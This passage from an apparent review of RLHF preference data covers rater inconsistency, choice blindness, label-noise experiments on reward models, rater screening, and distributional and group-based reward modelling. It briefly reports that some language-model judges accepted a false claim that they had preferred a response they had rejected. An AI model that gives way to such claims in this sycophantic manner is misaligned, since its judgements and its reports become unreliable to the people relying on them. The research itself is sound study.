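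Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency ratio, so developers couldn't use those traits to screen raters. Their study leaves open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### Choices that people don't recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested raters for choice blindness, the failure to notice that an experimenter has secretly reversed one's choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained some of their choices. For four pairs per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected response under a heading that said the person had selected it. The crowdworkers missed 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91% (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). In the original choice blindness experiment, which used photographs of faces,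 87% of swaps went unnoticed.

The result is weaker evidence about the original labels than it may seem. The swap came after people had chosen, and an ordinary labelling platform would have stored their real choice. To notice the swap, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, because the page showed only one. Some may also have noticed and said nothing. When answers to a questionnaire at the end were included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

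Their explanations suggest that many of the choices had real reasons behind them. In 69 of the 200 cases, people gave reasons that fit the response they had actually chosen, not the one on the page. In 42 cases they praised the swapped response for its own content, and 71 explanations were too vague to tell. (Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu reports a manual check.)

Researchers would have to show people the same pairs again to find out whether their labels are stable, and Wu leaves this to future work. The participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but that figure compares different people's choices, so it doesn't show how often people repeat their own.

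Choice blindness matters more when the stored label is wrong. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples, and nobody found the bug until months after release. Asking raters to explain their recorded choices might not reveal this kind of error.

Replacing people with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given only its choice, without reasons. This experiment, too, tests whether a judge defends an earlier choice, not whether it would make the same choice again.

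### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. He trained models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) on these pairs, and measured the average reward margin on test pairs, meaning how far a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. The margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

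Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, fell much more slowly. The table shows the results for DeBERTa.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

With 10% of labels reversed, the model changed its choice on 11.3% of pairs. About 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.9 percentage points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would miss nearly all of these changes. Some of them may be due to chance in training, since two models trained on the same labels also disagree about some close pairs.

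When 30% of the labels are wrong, accuracy falls by 4.5 points, so the abstract's phrase "virtually unchanged" no longer fits. Accuracy falls by 17.4 points when half the labels are wrong, because they then contain no information. The 4.5-point fall is therefore about a quarter of the most the model could lose.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily a problem. If a share f of labels is wrong, a response that should win with probability p instead wins with probability

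f + (1 − 2f) × p

As with guessing, the better response stays ahead, but a true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.42 when 16.3% of labels are wrong. Uniform flips change every response's Borda count in the same way, so the ranking wouldn't change if there were unlimited labels and the model could score each response independently. If all the gaps shrank by half, developers could compensate by halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

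Real reward models have limited data, however, and label errors do change their rankings. As Wu added errors, DeBERTa's rewards depended more on response length. When half the labels were wrong, the model learned nothing about quality but still tended to score longer responses higher (a rank correlation of 0.39).

To test how wrong labels affect the choice of responses, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. When that same model made the selection, the selected responses scored 0.335 higher than random ones. This gain shrank to almost nothing as the share of wrong labels in the selecting model's training data rose to 50%.

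This test exaggerates the advantage of clean labels because the judge and the best selector are the same model. An equally good model with slightly different preferences would also appear to do worse. The lack of any gain at 50% is expected, since those labels contain no information, and the steady decline at lower levels is more informative. Every corrupted model still gave its own picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who relied on those scores would see steady improvement.

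### Wrong labels on close pairs

Random flips may be a poor model of human inconsistency, because people are more likely to change their minds about close pairs. Wu therefore reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, in a separate test, the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed what both models learned and changed DeBERTa's choice on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the clearest pairs did much less harm and changed DeBERTa's choice on 23%.

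This is surprising, because labels that contradict a clear lead affect the Bradley-Terry loss most. Wu suggests that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. But reversing the labels on all of those pairs distorts them far more than an undecided rater would. Someone who can't choose picks each response about half the time, which weakens the labels on close pairs without reversing them.

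*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels improved it. This earlier result may be compatible with Wu's, although the two seem opposed. The earlier paper treats the labels as mistakes, which reversing would correct, while Wu reversed labels on pairs that were merely close. A small margin alone is therefore not enough reason for developers to change a label.

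### How much random noise a reward model tolerates

Several other studies suggest that random errors in the training labels do little harm to reward models. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed some of the labels in four public datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell fairly little until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

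Those percentages overstate how well the models perform, because guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that. A model that keeps 95% of its best accuracy is still right 66.5% of the time, but one that keeps 79% is right about 55% of the time, not far above chance. Larger models don't always tolerate errors better, despite what the comparison between DeBERTa and Gemma might suggest, since the lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF.

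Shen and colleagues found, as Wu did, that wrong labels mostly made the models less confident without reversing their choices. They see the lower confidence as an advantage. On UltraFeedback, where the original model was overconfident, reversing 30% of the labels cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a test that replaced labels with random ones. The average score on RewardBench, a public benchmark, was 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50%, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532 with 100%. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing 75% of labels makes only about 37.5% of them wrong. Scores fell little on safety and more on difficult chat questions and reasoning.

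Some disagreement between labels is useful. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated raters chose randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what perfectly consistent raters would have chosen. The trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, though slightly less clearly. Such errors are more common on close pairs, so their frequency indicates how large the gap between two responses is. Wu's random flips don't provide this information because they are equally common on close and clear pairs.

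Even when errors don't favour either response, developers need more labels to make up for them. For a close pair, they need about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many, where f is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is about 1.6 times as many when 10% are wrong and more than six times as many when 30% are.

None of these experiments measured how often inconsistent raters lean the same way, for example towards longer answers, because they used artificial errors. To do so, researchers would have to show people the same pairs weeks apart and check which response they switch to.

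## Collecting and modelling more than the mean

If no rater judged the same item twice, no statistical method can measure how consistent each rater is. Several remedies for averaging therefore must start when developers collect labels, and most of these are cheap.

### What to record

Suppose 200 raters supply 500 labels each. The developers could show each rater 25 pairs of responses that other raters also judge, then show the same 25 again some weeks later. This would take a tenth of each rater's labels. Five of the pairs could be the same for everyone and return in every later batch. The other 20 could come from a pool of 200 pairs, so that 20 people judge each one.

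Each label needs a rater identifier, which can be a random number. Developers can then subtract raters' disagreement with themselves from their disagreement with each other. Saravanan and colleagues proved that this gives the stable part of the disagreement between raters. The five permanent pairs serve as anchor items, which would reveal any drift in grades such as "much better".

The 5,000 repeats would measure the average rate of self-contradiction to within about one percentage point. Estimates for individual raters would be much less precise. A rater who really changes one answer in five could easily change anywhere from 4% to 36% of 25 answers, so developers shouldn't dismiss anyone on that evidence. The repeats would also leave a tenth fewer new pairs for training the reward model. This would increase random error by about 5%, because random error shrinks with the square root of the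 number of labels.

The ITU warns in its MUSHRA standard that an anchor's properties can strongly affect a test's results, and it prefers anchors whose flaws resemble those of the systems under test. For preference data, this suggests using ordinary pairs from earlier batches as anchors rather than pairs that match a very good answer with a very bad one.

Randomising which response comes first takes no extra work, but developers should also store the order. Broukhim and colleagues point out that balancing the order cancels its effect in the total but adds disagreement between individuals, and that nobody can correct a single binary choice afterwards. If developers store the order, they can at least estimate how much being shown second helps a response on average and account for it when fitting the model. Publishing the count of each answer, as well as the winner or the mean, takes a few extra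 columns.

### What more raters buy

Broukhim and colleagues also measured reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. A single reader's rating had a reliability of 0.24, so about three-quarters of the variation came from differences between raters and from error. Averaging over k raters leaves the first part alone and divides the rest by k, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

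reliability of k raters = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

where R is the reliability of one rater. For nine raters this is 2.16/2.92, or 0.74. Reaching 0.90 would take 29.

This figure counts both rater offsets and stable value disagreement as error. Offsets cancel in a comparison, so the figure isn't the reliability of preference labels. A reliability of 0.9 means another panel from the same population would produce nearly the same means, but every panel could contain the same dissatisfied minority.

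Nine raters per pair is a poor default for training data, because the same money buys one label each on nine times as many pairs, and fitting the reward model pools labels across pairs anyway. Large panels make more sense for the shared pairs and for test sets.

Developers can also assign more raters to prompts where they expect disagreement. Broukhim and colleagues first had language models rate the responses. When the models' scores for two responses were far apart, one person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel for 76% to 78% of prompts. When the scores were close, one person's rating matched the panel's for only 49% to 52%, about what chance would produce. The researchers suggest using two raters for prompts with a wide gap and three for the rest, which cuts the cost of rating the wide-gap prompts by a third.

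That experiment left out offensive and distressing material. The method could go wrong on value questions, because the language-model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner as often for pairs that raters disagreed on as for pairs they agreed on. With a confident judge, the method would then assign the fewest raters to some of the pairs that people disagree on.

### The best score a model can get

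Few votes per item also limit how accurate any model can appear. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, imagine an oracle that knows the true quality of every clip, meaning the score that the mean would approach with unlimited votes. Even the oracle would disagree with a real MOS, because a real MOS contains error. Its expected squared error is

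average variance of the votes on a clip / number of votes per clip

and its correlation with the MOS is

√(variance of true quality / variance of the MOS)

When each clip gets eight votes with a standard deviation of 0.8, the oracle's typical error is 0.28, so a network that achieves 0.28 has no measurable room to improve on that test.

The highest possible correlation is also the square root of the reliability, so the readers' figure of 0.24 gives these limits:

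| Raters per response | Reliability of the mean | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Calculating the limit requires the variance of the votes, which four of the 22 listening tests that Pieper and Voran examined didn't provide.

Preference labels have a similar ceiling. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF. If every pair divides people to the same degree, that agreement implies a 75.5% majority on each, so a model that always predicts the majority is right 75.5% of the time. If some pairs are unanimous and the rest split evenly, the ceiling is only 63%. The reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on helpfulness labels scored 72.6%, which may be close to the limit.

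For *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected three judgements for each comparison of two speech clips. Individual listeners matched the panel's majority 85.8% of the time, but each listener's own vote counted towards that majority, and the figure implies that any two of the three agreed only about 72% of the time. One of the models they trained matched the majority on 87% of the unanimous comparisons and 55% of the split ones. Three other listeners might well have reversed many of the split votes, so the 55% mostly reflects unstable labels.

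### Whom to exclude

Developers need to find the raters who click at random. MUSHRA's main check is a hidden copy of the original recording, which listeners can compare with the labelled original. The two are identical, so anyone who marks the copy down has reported a difference that doesn't exist. ITU can therefore exclude people who repeatedly do this without judging their taste.

The ITU is more careful where the right answer is less certain. It normally excludes raters who often score the middle anchor above 90. But if more than a quarter of the panel does so for a passage, the filtering probably did little audible damage to that passage, and nobody should be excluded for their scores on it. When a single score lies far from the others, experimenters should look for a technical fault and ask whether the score reflects the rater's opinion. They may remove it only if it is an error.

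A question about values has no hidden original to check raters against, so developers may be tempted to treat the majority's answer as the right one. Suppose they screen raters with 20 pairs of responses. In 16 pairs, one response is clearly better. The other four compare religious and secular advice on grief, and each time 80% of raters prefer the secular advice and 20% the religious. If the developers borrow MUSHRA's threshold and exclude anyone who disagrees with the majority on more than 15% of the pairs, they exclude every rater who prefers the religious advice all four times.

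Every careful rater in the minority disagrees with the majority on four of the 20 pairs and is removed. A careless rater from the majority who picks the wrong response a tenth of the time has an 87% chance of staying. The remaining labels on religious advice are almost unanimous, and the increased agreement between raters could easily be mistaken for better data.

Broukhim and colleagues checked raters by pairing a coherent response with a nonsensical one, so that there was a right answer. The check used one trial in 21 and excluded 12 of 106 people. Repeating pairs is also a fair check because it compares raters only with themselves, although removing inconsistent raters may still change a panel's average views.

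Fairness also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotation that extends the developers' own judgement, annotation that serves as evidence, and annotation that carries authority of its own. Screening for agreement suits the first role, but if raters have authority because they represent the public, it takes away some people's say. In its 2022 work on following instructions, OpenAI screened annotators for agreement, while Anthropic, in its work on helpfulness and harmlessness that year, banned only a few whose data were very poor.

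### Giving each response a range of values

Developers can also train a reward model that outputs more than one number per response. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model gives each response a distribution showing how its value varies with the hidden context. The simpler version outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve.

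To predict a comparison, the model in effect draws one value from each response's curve and picks the larger. The chance that A wins is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The loss for a label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher and both curves have a σ of 0.5. The model gives A a 92% chance, and a label that favours B costs 2.54. If σ(B) were 2, A's chance would be 69%, and the same label would cost only 1.16. Contradictory labels therefore push the spread up.

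Moving the two means closer would also lower the loss, so a single pair can't show which explanation is right, but other pairs can. If B wins about 40% of its comparisons whether the opponent is poor, average or excellent, a wide curve fits that record but a single score doesn't.

The second version replaces the bell curve with a row of evenly spaced values u, each with its own probability. Its loss is

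−log of the sum over all i and j of p(uᵢ | preferred) × p(uⱼ | rejected) × w

where w is 1 if uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower.

A dataset's explained variance shows how much of the variation in value the responses themselves account for:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

With bell curves, r² was 0.89 on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels, 0.77 on its harmlessness labels, and 0.53 on the mixture, so the method detected that the mixture combined two standards. The row-of-values version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Its r² was also lowest on the mixture, but it gave harmlessness alone the same 0.53 that the bell-curve version gave the mixture. Developers can therefore compare r² between datasets only if they use the same version, and no fixed threshold indicates hidden context.

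Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the spread to score responses cautiously, using the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of its mean. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is μ − 2.33σ. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one.

| Reward model trained on the mixture | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
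| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, scored by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Row of values, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Row of values, scored by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when scored by the mean. All the improvement came from the cautious scoring. Even the best result is well above the 3.7% of a model trained only on harmlessness labels. Developers could combine such a model with a helpfulness model if they had recorded which criterion each label was based on.

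A cautious scoring rule can also hurt the people it seems to protect. In the 80/20 example, where a fifth of raters strongly prefer B, B's value has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while A's has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The formula μ − 2.33σ assumes that values follow a bell curve, so it treats B's large benefit to a few people as a risk. It gives −7.3 for B and −0.1 for A, so A wins again, even though nobody values B below 0.

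Another weakness of the prediction formula is that it draws the two values independently, although in a real comparison one person judges both responses. Given the exact distributions in the 80/20 example, the model would predict that A wins 72% of the time, when A actually wins 80%. The distributions that best fit the labels may therefore differ from the true distributions of raters' values, however many labels there are.

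### Later distributional models

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine the spread. If every mean and standard deviation doubles, the fraction inside Φ stays the same, and so does every prediction. The paper solves this with two quality thresholds, which divide responses into poor, acceptable and good. If the thresholds are at 0 and 1, a response with an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 50% chance of passing the higher one must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

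They tested the method on four datasets with several labels per pair. Trained on MultiPref, one version picked the right response for 80.4% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 73.2% for bell curves without thresholds and 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the proportion of votes. But on PPE's human preferences, it scored 58.2%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

The spread may explain little of the gain on RewardBench. The threshold labels came from another reward model or a language-model judge, so this method had information that the others didn't. Each response's threshold labels were also derived from a single overall score, which doesn't capture disagreement between people.

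Wang and colleagues drop the bell curve, because the distribution of opinions can have several peaks. Their reward model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which may form separate clusters.

They compared these clusters with HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 0 to 4. The model produced separate clusters for 63.2% of the responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by no more than a point. The clusters carry some information about disagreement, but they don't reliably show whether people disagreed about any one response. Each response has only three to five ratings, so some of the apparent agreement is probably due to chance.

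### Separate rewards for groups

A distribution of values doesn't show whose values they are. With rater identifiers, developers can fit a separate reward for each rater or each group. PEBS models each rater separately, but only in how they use the scale. MaxMin-RLHF learns one reward model per group, then trains the language model to maximize the lowest group average.

Suppose six raters form one group and four another, and they value three responses as follows.

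| Response | Value to the six | Value to the four | Mean | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Six out of ten people rank A first, and A also wins the Borda count. B has the highest mean, and C is best for whichever group does worse.

The max-min choice depends on how the two groups' reward scales line up, which can't be learned from comparisons. Adding 2 to all the smaller group's values changes none of its choices, so a Bradley-Terry model fits both versions equally well. But after the addition, the lower of the two groups' values is 3 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so the max-min choice changes from C to B. Developers have to decide which rewards are equally bad for the two groups before they can say which group is worse off.

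Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, find that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, even though it seems designed for that case. Their alternative learns what the groups' preferences have in common instead of fitting each reward model separately, so a small group can benefit from everyone's labels. Both methods require the groups to be identified, but demographic traits predict individual preferences poorly.

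### Choosing among finished answers

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, leave the language model as it is. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the method selects the one with the highest value of

V = −(1/β) × log(average of e^(−β × rating))

This average gives low ratings extra weight. It approaches the ordinary mean as β nears 0 and the lowest rating as β grows. In the table above, V is highest for B when β is below about 0.41 and for C when β is above that. A variant, DARC-ε, finds the answers whose V is close to the highest, then picks the one that raters disagree about least.

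The researchers tested the method with human ratings on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. One group of raters supplied the scores used to choose answers, and a different group rated the chosen answers. Choosing the answer with the highest mean led to an average score of 7.56, compared with 8.08 for DARC-ε. The improvement was 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts where raters had disagreed least about the original choice, and 1.04 points on the fifth where they had disagreed most.

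DARC-ε produced a higher mean even though it doesn't maximise the mean. The likely reason is that, with few ratings, the answer with the highest mean often got there by luck, especially if its ratings vary widely, and a new panel scores it lower. Zou and colleagues make a similar point when they justify penalising spread. The higher score therefore shows that DARC-ε finds answers with a high average more reliably, not that it serves a minority better. The average of the worst tenth of prompts also rose, from 6.73 to 7.62, but those are prompts on which the whole panel gave low scores, not groups of people. When the method chose among answers from a model trained to tolerate wrong labels, it reduced disagreement but left the average at about 8.2.

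Few developers can collect several human ratings for every answer. One substitute is to rewrite each answer in slightly different styles and measure how much a reward model's score changes. The size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for length and average reward. The method adds 1.5% to 3.2% to response time.

### Disagreement among AI judges

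Language model judges also use scales differently from people. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a judge ranked responses about as consistently as a human annotator but gave some advice an average score of 2.5, while people gave it 3.3.

Averaging judges' scores has the same problem as averaging human ratings. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions with scores from different judges. Training on the average of two judges' scores gave a test score of 0.307, compared with 0.338 for the better judge alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. The best version, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364, though one of its two judges, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the test.

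Leaving out disputed answers makes sense if one judge has misread a medical fact, but if the judges disagree about values, it keeps the language model from learning anything from the dispute.

### One answer still has to be chosen

An obvious objection to all these methods is that a chatbot must give a single response. However faithfully developers preserve the distribution of opinion, they must eventually reduce it to that one response, by averaging or something like it.

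The objection is right that a rule is needed. The table of three responses contains everybody's values, but the best response is A under a majority vote, B under the mean and C under the lowest group value. The usual method also applies a rule, the Borda count, which few developers choose deliberately. Keeping the distribution lets them compare several rules on the same labels. The choice of rule matters only when the rules favour different responses, and then someone has to defend a decision that would otherwise have gone unnoticed during fitting.

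A model can also avoid giving everyone the same answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) matches the distribution of a model's answers to the distribution of human values. If 80% of people want A and 20% want B, the model answers A 80% of the time. This represents opinion accurately, but a random user gets the answer they prefer only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if the model always answers A. The paper also mentions Overton alignment, in which the model sets out the range of reasonable views in one response, and steerable alignment, in which it adapts to a stated perspective. Adapting to a perspective doesn't settle which requests the model should refuse.

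### Do the trained models improve?

A reward model that fits labels better doesn't necessarily train a better model. *EditScore* (2025), a study of image editing, compared reward models trained on labels from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was the more accurate annotator (75.5% against 70.5%), but *EditScore* reports that the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels produced a slightly better image model, whether GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 did the grading. It attributes this to the wider spread of GPT-4.1's scores, which gave a stronger training signal.

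Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models, so the fall from 25% to 13% is not direct evidence of how a chatbot would behave. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with their reward model, and it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 when two reward models that give single scores were used instead. But for ordinary reinforcement learning their method averages the 32 rewards into one, so the distribution itself may have contributed little. When they used the spread to choose among finished answers, accuracy rose by less than 0.4 percentage points.

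Fang and colleagues found larger differences. With their thresholds, the language model's scores stayed stable and high throughout training, while bell curves without thresholds and majority labels both produced models that soon got worse. Another reward model gave each response a single score, so the test couldn't show whether the thresholds better served people who disagree. Mukherjee and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's, though the typical gain across their tasks was smaller.

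*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares ways of storing disagreement by their effect on the trained model's toxicity.

| How the training data treat disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

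Keeping only unanimous items also leaves less training data, which could explain much of that method's poor result. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment is stronger evidence against discarding labels than for modelling their distribution.
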